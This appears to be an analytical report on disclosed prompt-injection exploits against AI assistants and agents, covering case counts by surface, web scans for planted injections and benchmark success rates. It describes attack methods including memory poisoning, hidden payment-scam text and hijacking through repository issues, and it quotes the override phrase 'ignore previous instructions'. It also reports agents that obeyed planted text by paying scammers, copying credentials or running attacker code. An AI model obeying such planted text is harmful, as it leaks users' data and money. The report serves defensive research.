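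TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers the same research and mentions MINJA, an attack that poisons an agent's memory through ordinary queries. If an agent keeps one memory for many users, an attacker can use it as an ordinary customer and leave a record that the agent later retrieves for someone else. The attacker types the text in, which would normally exclude the case as direct injection, but the victim is another person who never saw it. Such a case fits best in the memory row, which has no entries yet. A published exploit of this kind against a deployed product would be the first.

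An outsider's text, once saved to memory, can have the same standing as a tool description or a skill. A filter on incoming mail has no effect on a note the agent saved last month. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of information came from, asking the user before anything goes into lasting memory, and logging every write. OpenClaw says it is considering all three.

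## How did the mix change as assistants gained tools?

Most of the earliest exploits used web pages, while nearly all the attacks described so far on repositories, tool descriptions and skills date from 2025 or 2026. Splitting the 36-case table into the three periods that Brodt and colleagues use gives a rough measure of that change. The counts below follow the first-named rule and leave out the four direct injections, all from 2024.

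| Surface | 2023 | 2024 | January 2025 to January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Repository content | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Document | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Email | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Link | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chat message | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Invitation, form, ticket, tool description | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 21 |

Web pages were used in seven of the first 11 cases but three of the last 21, while repository content went from none to six. The remaining 12 cases in the last period were spread across eight other surfaces. Nine of those 12 involved things people send or share at work, such as emails and documents, up from three in the two earlier periods combined.

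### How firm is the change?

With so few cases, each share has a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval for a share p̂ of n cases is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent. For repository content in the last period (6 of 21) it runs from about 14 to 50 per cent, and for web pages (3 of 21) from about 5 to 35 per cent. The intervals overlap a good deal, so the table doesn't establish that repositories overtook web pages. One of the three web cases, the Devin port attack, is also there only because Chang and colleagues identify its source as a web page.

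The evidence for a fall in the share of web pages is stronger than the evidence for a rise in the share of repositories. If the 32 cases were in random order, the chance that seven or more of the ten web cases would be among the first 11 is about 0.7 per cent. All six repository cases are among the last 21, which would happen in a random order about 6 per cent of the time.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent draws from all exploits, but they aren't. Eight of the 21 cases in the last period date from August 2025, including four of the six repository cases, and Johann Rehberger published at least two of those eight. Maloyan and Namiot write that successful attacks by sophisticated attackers may never become public. So the calculations show that the table's contents changed, but attackers' behaviour may not have changed in the same way.

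### A sample for February to November 2026

The 36-case table ends in January 2026, so the table below continues it with a new sample compiled for this comparison. The sample starts from the articles that The Hacker News, a security news site, filed under "Prompt Injection" between 1 February and 21 November 2026. It includes a disclosure if planted text could reach a product, or a class of products, that someone other than the attacker was using. If one article covers separate attacks by two teams, each attack gets its own row.

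The listing has no articles from 12 June to 6 July, so three disclosures from elsewhere cover that period. One comes from The Hacker News under a different heading. The other two come from the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) and *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team.

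The rule excludes product announcements, simulations and surveys of text found on live websites. It also excludes flaws that attackers can exploit without getting the model to follow instructions. In ClawJacked, for example, a web page's JavaScript connected directly to the victim's copy of OpenClaw. Dates are those of the article or notice.

| Date (2026) | Product | Where the text was | Surface | Source |
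| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 February | Docker's Ask Gordon | Label in a Docker image | None fits | The Hacker News |
| 20 February | Cline | Title of a GitHub issue | Repository content | The Hacker News |
| 24 February | GitHub Copilot in Codespaces | GitHub issue | Repository content | The Hacker News |
| 11 March | Comet | Scam page | Web page | The Hacker News |
| 21 April | Google Antigravity | Unclear | Unclear | The Hacker News |
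| 29 May | ChatGPT | Page to be summarised | Web page | The Hacker News |
| 3 June | Gemini on Android | Message shown as a notification | Chat message | The Hacker News |
| 4 June | Claude Code GitHub Action | GitHub issue | Repository content | The Hacker News |
| 11 June | OpenClaw | Shared contact or location pin | Chat message | The Hacker News |
| 11 June | OpenClaw | Plain email | Email | The Hacker News |
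| 12 June | Coding agents | Fake error report | Ticket | The Hacker News |
| 15 June | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Crafted link | Link | OECD |
| 2 July | AI browsers | Imaginary game | Web page | ThaiCERT |
| 7 July | GitHub Agentic Workflows | GitHub issue | Repository content | The Hacker News |
| 8 July | Coding assistants | Project registered under a name that assistants invent | Repository content | The Hacker News |
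| 13 July | OpenClaw and a Claude agent | Email | Email | The Hacker News |
| 16 July | Browser and coding agents | Product review | Web page | The Hacker News |
| 21 July | Kiro, Amazon's coding tool | Hidden text on a page | Web page | The Hacker News |
| 22 July | Azure DevOps MCP server | Hidden comment in a pull request | Repository content | The Hacker News |
| 30 July | Copilot for Word | Hidden text in a Word file | Document | The Hacker News |
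| 8 August | Atlassian Rovo | Uploaded file | Document | The Hacker News |
| 8 August | Atlassian Rovo | Crafted link | Link | The Hacker News |
| 11 August | Coding assistants | Malicious MCP server | Tool description | The Hacker News |
| 18 August | Microsoft Copilot Personal | Crafted link | Link | The Hacker News |
| 20 August | Grok | Page to be summarised | Web page | The Hacker News |
| 21 November | Meta Muse | Malicious page | Web page | The Hacker News |

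The 26 rows include seven for web pages, six for repository content and three for links. Documents, emails and chat messages account for two each, and tickets and tool descriptions for one each. The Wilson intervals are 14 to 46 per cent for web pages and 11 to 42 per cent for repositories, so this sample can't show which is more common either.

Four of the web rows are doubtful:

- **Comet.** The scam page may have deceived the browser as it would a person, without giving it instructions.
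- **ChatGPT.** Permiso's first test used a README on GitHub, which would make the surface repository content.
- **AI browsers.** BioShocking counts as a web page because its targets are browsers.
- **Product review.** This is the agent data injection attack, whose text contains no instruction.

If all four go against web pages, repositories lead by seven to three.

The sample also can't show a trend within the year, because 19 of its 26 disclosures date from June to August and only one is later than 20 August. It omits several 2026 cases described earlier, including the web-form attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce and the spreadsheet attack on Ramp. It also omits an attack reported in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, in which Salt Labs emailed obfuscated code to the agent Manus. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it and warned the user only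 afterwards.

Varonis disclosed all three link exploits in the sample and had also published Reprompt in January. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the June case as a prompt in a link's parameter combined with two ordinary web security bugs. Counting Reprompt, Varonis found parameters of this kind in three assistants, and twice in Microsoft's consumer Copilot. This suggests that links were easy to exploit for anyone who checked, but it doesn't show that they were becoming more popular with attackers.

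### Did attacks leave web pages, or did new products arrive?

Web pages' share of cases could have fallen because researchers stopped attacking through them, or because web attacks continued while new products that read other things added cases. Absolute counts only partly settle this. The 36-case table has two web cases in 2023, five in 2024 and three in the last period, or two, five and five if links are included. The number of web attacks didn't grow after 2024, but it didn't collapse either.

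Sorting the cases by product is more informative. Brodt and colleagues label each case with a category, and the table below combines those categories into three groups. The grouping is new for the 2026 sample.

| Product type | 2023 and 2024 | January 2025 to January 2026 | New sample, February to November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding tools | 0 | 7, none through a web page | 11, one through a web page |
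| Workplace assistants | 2, none through a web page | 6, none through a web page | 4, none through a web page |
| Browsers, chatbots, other agents | 9, seven through web pages | 8, three through web pages | 11, six through web pages |

Coding tools and workplace assistants account for two of the first 11 cases and 13 of the next 21. None of those 15 attacks began on a web page. Brodt and colleagues say coding assistants draw attention because they can run code and have access to sensitive credentials.

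The arrival of coding and workplace products explains roughly two-thirds of the fall in web pages' share of cases, from 64 per cent to 14 per cent. If web pages had kept their earlier share (seven of nine) among other products, they would have accounted for about six of the 21 cases in the last period, or 30 per cent.

The remaining third is about three cases, and the selection of cases could explain it. The table omits Brave's two 2025 attacks on AI browsers, and adding them would make it five web cases out of ten for those products. The table also counts IdentityMesh as repository content because its text was in a GitHub issue, although the Comet browser opened the issue like any other page.

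The 2026 sample also fits the view that web attacks continued as new products arrived. Six of its 11 attacks on browsers, chatbots and other agents used web pages, up from three of eight in the previous period. Six of its 11 attacks on coding tools used repository content, close to the earlier four of seven. The mix within each kind of product looks fairly stable, though the samples are small.

Disclosed exploits have also begun to use web pages against products that were once attacked mainly through other surfaces. The Hacker News reports that asking Kiro, a coding tool, to summarise a web page was enough to make it rewrite its own settings and run an attacker's code. Meta's Muse can use a person's connected accounts and make purchases, but the published attack on it still began with a web page.

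Evidence from outside the disclosures also suggests that attackers have not abandoned web pages, though it concerns planted text and not successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement of a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

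A Menlo survey cited by TechRadar suggests why the other surfaces grew anyway. Consumers had given agents access to their email (36 per cent), web browsers (33 per cent), messaging apps (31 per cent), cloud storage (29 per cent) and calendars (27 per cent). An attacker who can write to any of these has nearly as many potential victims as one who can write to a web page.

### How quickly did exploits follow new features?

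If new products explain the change, exploits should appear soon after each launch. This delay is easier to measure for individual products than for whole classes of feature. Browsing, mail connectors and coding agents have no single release date, because companies added them one product at a time.

| What was new | Start | First exploit described here | Delay until publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
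| Notion's AI agents | September 2025 | PDF | 1 day |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Word file | 2 days |
| Claude Computer Use | October 2024 | Web page | Days |
| Cline's automated issue sorting | 21 December 2025 | Issue title | 50 days |
| Meta Muse | 8 September 2026 | Web page | 73 days |
| MCP | November 2024 | Tool description | About 4 months |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | February 2026 | GitHub issue | About 5 months |

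The three shortest delays involve old surfaces. Researchers already knew that text in a web page or a file could steer a model, so they only had to try it on the new product. Tool descriptions were a new surface, and the first published attack took months to appear. One case can't show that new surfaces generally take longer.

The longer delays are weaker evidence of how hard an attack was to find, because researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing. Khan reported the Cline flaw privately after 11 days and published it after 50. According to The Hacker News, a researcher reported the flaw in Anthropic's GitHub Action in January and Anthropic fixed it within four days, but the article appeared in June. Varonis reported its August attack on Copilot Personal in December 2025. The gap between GitHub launching Agentic Workflows and Noma Security publishing its exploit could therefore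 be mostly time spent waiting for a fix.

Some companies don't publish the attacks reported to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covers Aonan Guan's attacks on three agents connected to GitHub. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount, but none issued a public advisory or a CVE identifier. Such a case would have no public disclosure date unless the researcher wrote it up.

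These lags make the boundaries between the periods above imprecise. Docker fixed the Ask Gordon flaw in November 2025, so counting by date of fix would move it from the 2026 sample into the previous period. The first use of a surface can also appear much too late in the 36-case table. The table's earliest document case is from December 2025, but HiddenLayer used a PDF against Claude Computer Use in October 2024, so measuring the delay from the table alone would overestimate it by 14 months.

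## What do people find when they look for real attacks?

Researchers staged nearly all the exploits counted so far. Several groups have searched for text that other people planted where real systems could read it. They mostly searched the public web, where they found thousands of injections. Most are meant to spoil a crawler's output, keep AI systems away from a site's content or promote the site's owner. None of the five main web reports shows a victim.

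### Five searches of the web

The most detailed search is the scan of 1.2 billion addresses mentioned earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The addresses came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Google searched the same archive. The other three reports come from security companies that also sell defenses against such attacks. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes attacks found by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes attacks found by Forcepoint, and Zscaler published its own findings in July.

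| Search | Where it looked | How it picked out injections | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khodayari and colleagues | About half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, plus two catalogues of internet-facing servers | 3,963 phrases, then review by people | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each | Common phrases, then Gemini, then people | Six kinds of injection, no totals |
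| Unit 42 | The company's telemetry (data from its own products and sensors) | Not stated | 12 examples and the share of each aim, no total |
| Forcepoint | The company's telemetry | Four phrases | 10 examples |
| Zscaler | Not stated | Not stated | Two campaigns, 11 sites |

Khodayari and colleagues gathered known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers and published attacks, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to catch variations. The phrases matched 27,860 passages in Common Crawl. After review, 12,075 of those (43 per cent) were found to be real injections, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Many of the rejected matches were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. Google also found that most of its first matches were educational material.

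Searching by phrase also shapes the results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of their injections try to replace the model's task outright, which is to be expected in a collection built from phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Their search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded as a business request to a human reader, even if somebody had posted it on a web page. Google found mostly unsophisticated injections and few of the data-stealing techniques that researchers published in 2025. Its first filter also looked for well-known phrases, so it would tend to catch crude injections and miss careful ones. Google acknowledges that the filter may miss uncommon wording.

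The reports overlap too, so adding up the security companies' examples would count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both include a site with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42 and Zscaler list the same running-shoe site.

### Who planted the text

In many of the published web exploits, the attacker writes on somebody else's site, as in the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet. In Common Crawl, however, Khodayari and colleagues attribute 80.6 per cent of the injections to the site's own operator. Another 17.6 per cent are in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements and product listings. Only 220 injections, or 1.8 per cent, are in comments and other contributions from users.

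There are also far fewer authors than pages, since 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the 15,387 injections. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts (a host is roughly one website or server). A custom HTTP header called X-LLM appears on 1,017. HTTP headers are lines that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't show. The two counts are so close that both probably come from one server setting copied about a thousand times. If so, about half of the 2,042 hosts in the study carry the same text.

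Sewani considers shared templates a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but say their data doesn't show coordination. People copy jokes and configuration files from each other, so repetition alone is weak evidence of a campaign. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

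### What the text is for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by meaning, then labelled each group by hand. An injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
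| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive text tells a model to produce useless output, such as a long run of random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify this text as offensive, but its author is usually the site's owner and its target is usually a crawler or scraper. Many of these owners may just want scrapers to leave, which would make their text closer to the defensive rows. The bot detectors tell a model to include a certain word in its reply, so that a website can recognise automated sign-ups or posts. Some employers do this in job application forms to catch applicants who use an agent.

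The gap between this table and the published exploits is widest for data theft. EchoLeak, CamoLeak, GeminiJack and many other demonstrations were designed to steal data, but only 13 of the 15,387 injections attempt it. Nine are requests for the model's system prompt, and four are requests for secrets. Another 157 contain destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Together these come to at most 170 injections, about 1 per cent of the collection.

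Google reports similar categories: pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to keep agents away, theft and destruction. One site sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google's example of data theft comes from a site whose author was running an experiment. Google concludes that it mostly found individual site owners trying out experiments or pranks, but it gives no count, so readers can't calculate the percentage.

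Google also gave no base figure for its best-known number, the 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google repeated the same scan on several versions of the archive, which is a sensible way to measure a trend, but if the base is small, a few new sites with many pages could produce a rise of that size.

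### When a joke counts as an attack

The security companies describe their finds in more alarming terms. By the aims that Sewani gives, Forcepoint's ten examples break down as follows (the grouping is this report's own):

- three try to make the assistant refuse or produce something irrelevant
- two promote the site or its owner
- two ask for money
- one asks for an API key
- one orders the deletion of files
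- one sends the agent to a site's administration page

Several of these look like jokes or puzzles. One hidden paragraph is a request to credit the site's author and use the word "cows" repeatedly. Another is an instruction to write a poem about corn. The page that requests an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. A fourth contains a fake Anthropic control code in a comment labelled "AI funnies". The simpler reading of the label is that the author thought it was funny, though Sewani interprets it as cover in case somebody reviews the code.

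Sewani also says that one of the most widely deployed patterns is an injection that sends readers to the site's own address. It closely resembles a template in the Common Crawl data that appears 1,262 times on 359 pages, all on one host. Both probably come from the same site, in which case one owner wrote every copy.

Unit 42 grades severity by the instruction in the text, not by its effect. A line in a page's code telling an agent to delete its database is therefore "critical", even if no agent with a database ever reads the page. The most common aim in Unit 42's telemetry is irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 per cent and evading content moderation at 9.5 per cent. Visible plain text accounts for 37.8 per cent of Unit 42's cases, whereas only 236 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were visible on the rendered page. Half of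 theirs were in HTTP headers, which Unit 42 doesn't list as a hiding place, so the two groups evidently collected different things.

### The advertisement check and the fake licence key

Unit 42's strongest case, first reported in December 2025, is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text is meant to convince an AI ad checker that a compliance team has already approved the ad. The page contains 24 injections that use different methods, including tiny type, encoded text and instructions in several languages. Labels in the page's code identify the layers of injections.

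This was clearly a serious attack, since the page existed to take buyers' money and the injection had a specific purpose. However, Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed advertisement checker. The attacker may have made 24 attempts to be thorough, or because they couldn't tell which would work.

Zscaler found a payment scam on a page that poses as the documentation for a Python library. The operators filled the page with search terms so that coding agents looking for the library would find the page instead. They use hidden text and structured data meant for search engines to tell the agent that it needs a $3 developer licence to clear an error. The page accepts cards or cryptocurrency and then produces a fake key. The operators also have ten GitHub projects that link to similar sites.

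Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it on this page with 26 models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was at risk. The cryptocurrency wallet on the page had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Human developers can also see the payment options, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

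The second campaign is an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, rather than a payment scam. Its hidden text instructs models to rank the fake site first. Mascellino also reports that two of the 26 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake, each in a different test without the real site for comparison, and that no model accepted it when the real site was present.

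The payment scam's text presents the purchase as a routine step, so a search for phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions could easily miss it. The classification by Khodayari and colleagues also has no category for payment fraud. Their 1 per cent figure for theft and destruction therefore doesn't measure how much harmful text the web contains.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a database entry labelled "AI generated", overstates the Zscaler case. It describes agents making unauthorised payments and users losing money, but the only agent payments in Zscaler's report took place in its own sandbox. A victim count based on such entries would include victims Zscaler never reported.

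### How often the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the distinct injections they found, each on a page it came from. They asked 13 models to summarise each page, supplied in four formats: plain text, HTML, the raw server response with its headers, and a snapshot of the rendered page. They read all 5,200 answers by hand.

| Format | Share of runs in which the model obeyed | Share of runs that failed with an error |
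| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Page snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, in 8 per cent of runs, while commercial models obeyed in five of 800 runs across all formats. Plain text is the riskiest format because it removes the evidence that a passage was hidden, which is also why white text in a PDF works. The figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some pages were too long for the model and produced an error instead of an answer.

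In six runs, the model warned about the injection but still followed it, for example by answering in German.

These rates are far below those in staged attacks such as the README study, where agents leaked data in up to 85 per cent of cases. The agents in that study were told to carry out the document's instructions, whereas these models only had to summarise a page. They also had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have deleted or bought anything. The 1.6 per cent figure counts each distinct wording once, so it isn't the success rate of the whole collection, in which a few templates dominate. About half the injections are in headers, which an assistant that reads only extracted page text never receives.

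Even a low rate matters when text stays online for years and many readers see it. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection at that time.

### Documents and memory

Outside web pages, the planted text found so far is mostly self-promotion. Unit 42 lists two earlier examples from documents, "hire me" prompts in résumés and requests for favourable reviews that authors hid in preprints (academic papers posted online before review). A check of 196,682 résumés in May 2026 found hidden text in about 1 per cent of them. That is a much higher rate than on the web, but hidden text also includes keywords that applicants add for conventional screening software, which are not prompt injection. In July 2026, hidden text also turned up in a US court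 filing.

In all three settings, the author stands to gain from one decision and can guess that an AI system may help make it. A site owner who plants text for passing crawlers knows much less about the reader. A few injections in the Common Crawl data also try to influence such a decision. These 48 injections, on 23 hosts, promote a job candidate.

Microsoft's February report on memory describes 31 companies that planted text through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. These cases are the best evidence that ordinary businesses, not just pranksters, plant text for assistants to save. Promoting a company does much less harm than leaking a user's passwords, but both attacks depend on an assistant saving a note that its user didn't ask for.

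### Confirmed victims

The clearest harm to people outside a test came through a code repository. In the Cline case, an issue title very probably started a chain of events that ended with strangers installing a tampered tool. The searches of the web found nothing comparable, though they covered billions of pages.

Email is harder to judge because none of the five searches included private mailboxes, so their results neither support nor rule out real email attacks. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, but outsiders can't check this. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* may sound like a report of a real campaign, but it describes an email attack that Forcepoint tested in a laboratory on a single summariser without safeguards.

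### Why the web looks dominant

Almost everything above comes from the web because anyone can search it. Google calls the public web "particularly easy to observe" among the channels an attacker might use, and chose Common Crawl because it was easy to access and others could repeat the work. Common Crawl also keeps monthly snapshots, so Google could measure a trend. Khodayari and colleagues could use the public Internet Archive to check which pages had contained an injection a year before.

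Only the recipient, their employer and the mail provider can look for an injected email in a private mailbox. A provider could scan the mail it carries, but outside researchers couldn't repeat the scan, and victims may have no reason to report a message that looked like ordinary business. The same applies to calendars, shared drives and company chat. The number of injections found on each surface therefore depends heavily on who can search it, a problem that also affects the published exploits.

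These searches also miss parts of the web. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, which excludes most social media, and Google has left social media for a separate study. Khodayari and colleagues searched only text, so they would have missed instructions inside images, and they say they may also have missed injections in languages other than English.

They also couldn't detect sites that show the injected page only to a particular AI agent, as Tenable's test site did with ChatGPT's search bot.

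## What can the count show about attackers' preferences?

Researchers or journalists staged all 32 indirect cases in the 36-case table, so the count directly measures what they tried and published. It is evidence about attackers' preferences only if attackers choose surfaces in the same way. Web pages lead the table, but that alone doesn't show that attackers prefer them or that they are the most dangerous thing an assistant can read.

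### How an exploit gets into the record

A simple model separates the reasons why one surface might have more published exploits than another. For surface i, let

- Pᵢ be the number of products that read that kind of content
- Eᵢ be the number of serious attempts researchers make on each product
- Sᵢ be the share of those attempts that produce a working exploit
- Dᵢ be the share of working exploits that become public.

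The surface's share of the record is then

shareᵢ = PᵢEᵢSᵢDᵢ / Σⱼ PⱼEⱼSⱼDⱼ

The formula does not include the number of real attacks. The record is still of some use as a guide to attackers' behaviour, because they would also want many targets (P) and a good chance of success (S). But E depends on researchers, and D depends on researchers and vendors.

In this invented example, attackers use two surfaces equally often:

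| | Surface A | Surface B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Products that read it | 20 | 10 |
| Researchers' attempts per product | 3 | 2 |
| Attempts that work | 20% | 20% |
| Working exploits that become public | 50% | 25% |
| Exploits in the record | 6 | 1 |

Surface A accounts for 86 per cent of the recorded cases but only half of the attacks. No single factor differs by more than two to one between the surfaces, but the differences multiply. In the 36-case table, web pages lead email by ten cases to four, and an advantage for web pages of about 26 per cent on each of the four factors would be enough to produce that lead.

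The model is crude because the factors affect one another. For example, researchers presumably put more effort into surfaces where they expect to succeed. But it shows which quantities someone would have to measure before treating the count as a ranking of attackers' choices.

### Effort: who did the looking

The reference list of Brodt and colleagues identifies who published each case. Twelve of the 36 are Johann Rehberger's work, and ten of those citations lead to his blog. One of the twelve is a direct injection, which leaves 11 of the 32 indirect cases. Counting them by surface, under the first-named rule, gives this:

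| Surface | All cases | Rehberger | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Repository content | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Email | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Document | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other surfaces | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 32 | 11 | 21 |

Without Rehberger's cases, the top four surfaces tie at three each, so web pages' lead in this table comes from one person's work.

This test is too severe in one respect, because other people would have found some of the same flaws without Rehberger. For example, two other researchers or teams had independently found the Copilot flaw he reported in June 2025.

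The change over time remains when Rehberger's cases are excluded. Web pages then account for three of the six cases up to the end of 2024 and none of the 15 after that, because all three web cases from 2025 onwards are his.

Security companies published 15 of the 21 cases that aren't Rehberger's, and none of the 15 began on a web page. They entered through documents, repositories, emails, chat messages, links, a form, a ticket and a tool description. Three of the other six cases did use web pages, and they came from two academic teams and a newspaper. This may be because the companies sell to businesses, whose valuable data sits in mailboxes and workspaces, so they look there. Dates don't fully explain the difference, because from 2025 onwards three of Rehberger's six cases used web pages and none of the companies' 14 did. The selection of cases may also explain part of it. For example, the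 table omits Brave's 2025 web-page attacks.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also influence what researchers work on. Each programme must decide whether showing that planted text steers the model is enough, or whether the researcher must show stolen data or a command that ran. OpenClaw's policy sets the stricter requirement, and Microsoft's dismissal of Rehberger's first Copilot report had a similar effect.

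Decisions like these lead researchers to look for products where they can complete the attack chain. That favours surfaces read by assistants that can send data out or run code, and leaves out those where an attacker can only slant an answer. The 36-case table fits this, since Brodt and colleagues found that data theft was the most common outcome. Only two of the 32 indirect cases ended with just a manipulated response.

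Money is probably a weaker influence than scope. The $100 and $500 that Anthropic and GitHub paid Aonan Guan would not cover many hours of a specialist's time. Security companies also benefit from the publicity an exploit brings, which gives them a reason to test products their customers have heard of soon after launch, as PromptArmor did with Claude Cowork.

### Publication: which working exploits become public

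Vendors can fix hosted assistants silently, but they have to announce flaws in software that people install, because users need to update it. Flaws in coding tools therefore often have CVE numbers, while those in hosted assistants only sometimes do.

A collection built from CVE records can look very different from the 36 cases. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 72 flaws in AI agents from public CVEs and security issues dated 2023 to 2025. They kept a flaw only if they could run the vulnerable version without proprietary infrastructure. The rule suits a test that others should be able to repeat, but it excludes ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. All 72 flaws come from 12 open-source projects, with 22 from GPT_Academic alone.

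In 13 of the test set's 72 cases (18 per cent), the attack begins in an external source that the agent later reads, such as a retrieved document. In the 36-case table, 89 per cent are indirect. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the 72 are ordinary software flaws such as path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder). But anyone who treated the test set as a sample of attacks on agents would conclude that planted content is a minor route.

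Automated auditing may widen the gap. Liang and colleagues' system reads a project's source code, traces where outside text can reach a sensitive operation, and then tries the attack on a running copy. It found and exploited an average of 59.3 per cent of the flaws over three runs, compared with 38.4 per cent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Such systems will presumably find more flaws in open-source agents, but outsiders can't examine hosted assistants in the same way.

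Edited lists add another layer of selection. OWASP publishes quarterly round-ups of exploits against AI systems. Its second-quarter edition for 2026 covers "six selected cases", which illustrate the quarter's exploits but can't be used to measure them. The third-quarter edition gives CVE numbers only where they exist. The first-quarter edition runs to 11 April and the second-quarter edition begins on 1 April, so adding them up could count a case from early April twice.

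The public record may overrepresent reports that vendors refused and underrepresent those they accepted, because a researcher whose report is turned down has little reason to keep quiet. PromptArmor and Permiso both published after such refusals, whereas Guan's three paid reports became public only because he wrote about them. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how many accepted reports stayed private.

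### Success: does the surface change the result?

If the same planted text worked far more often in an email than on a web page, the record would probably contain more email exploits, and attackers would have a reason to prefer email. Testing whether it does requires putting the same text on each surface while keeping the model, the task and the agent's software the same.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing the necessary tools. Its benchmark has 40 tasks for a command-line agent, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation, and 56 attacks with aims such as stealing credentials or installing a malicious package. The attacker's text goes into file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives. Software records which of 12 kinds of input the agent was reading at each step. Across 19 models and 26,220 attack runs without defences, a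 language model judged that the agent had acted on the planted text in 19.6 per cent of runs on average.

Nguyen and colleagues break this figure down by model, task and type of harm but don't report success by surface with the text held fixed. Their design would make that comparison hard to extract, because each attack comes with a list of places where it can go, and the software runs it only on tasks that have one of those places. Surface, wording and task therefore change together. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini followed instructions in a fake security audit in terminal output and copied a user's cloud credentials into a project file. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised and rejected a request in a data file to enable remote access. These examples differ in model, request and task as well as surface.

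Even a clean comparison from this benchmark would only rank injection locations within one kind of workspace. Most of them would count as repository content in this report, so the result wouldn't show whether injections work better through email or web pages.

The benchmark is more informative about other factors that affect success. Success rates ranged from 4.6 per cent on an image-processing task to 51.6 per cent on a technical writing task, and from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent across models. The lowest model rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from runs that a spending limit cut short. All these rates may be too low, because in a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied.

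Whether an attack works also depends on the agent's software. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had worked against their simple test agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model structured tools. Only 102 (22.4 per cent) worked again. Some of the drop could be due to chance, since they replayed only combinations that had already succeeded. Still, a success rate measured in one agent is a poor estimate for another, even when the planted text and the model are the same.

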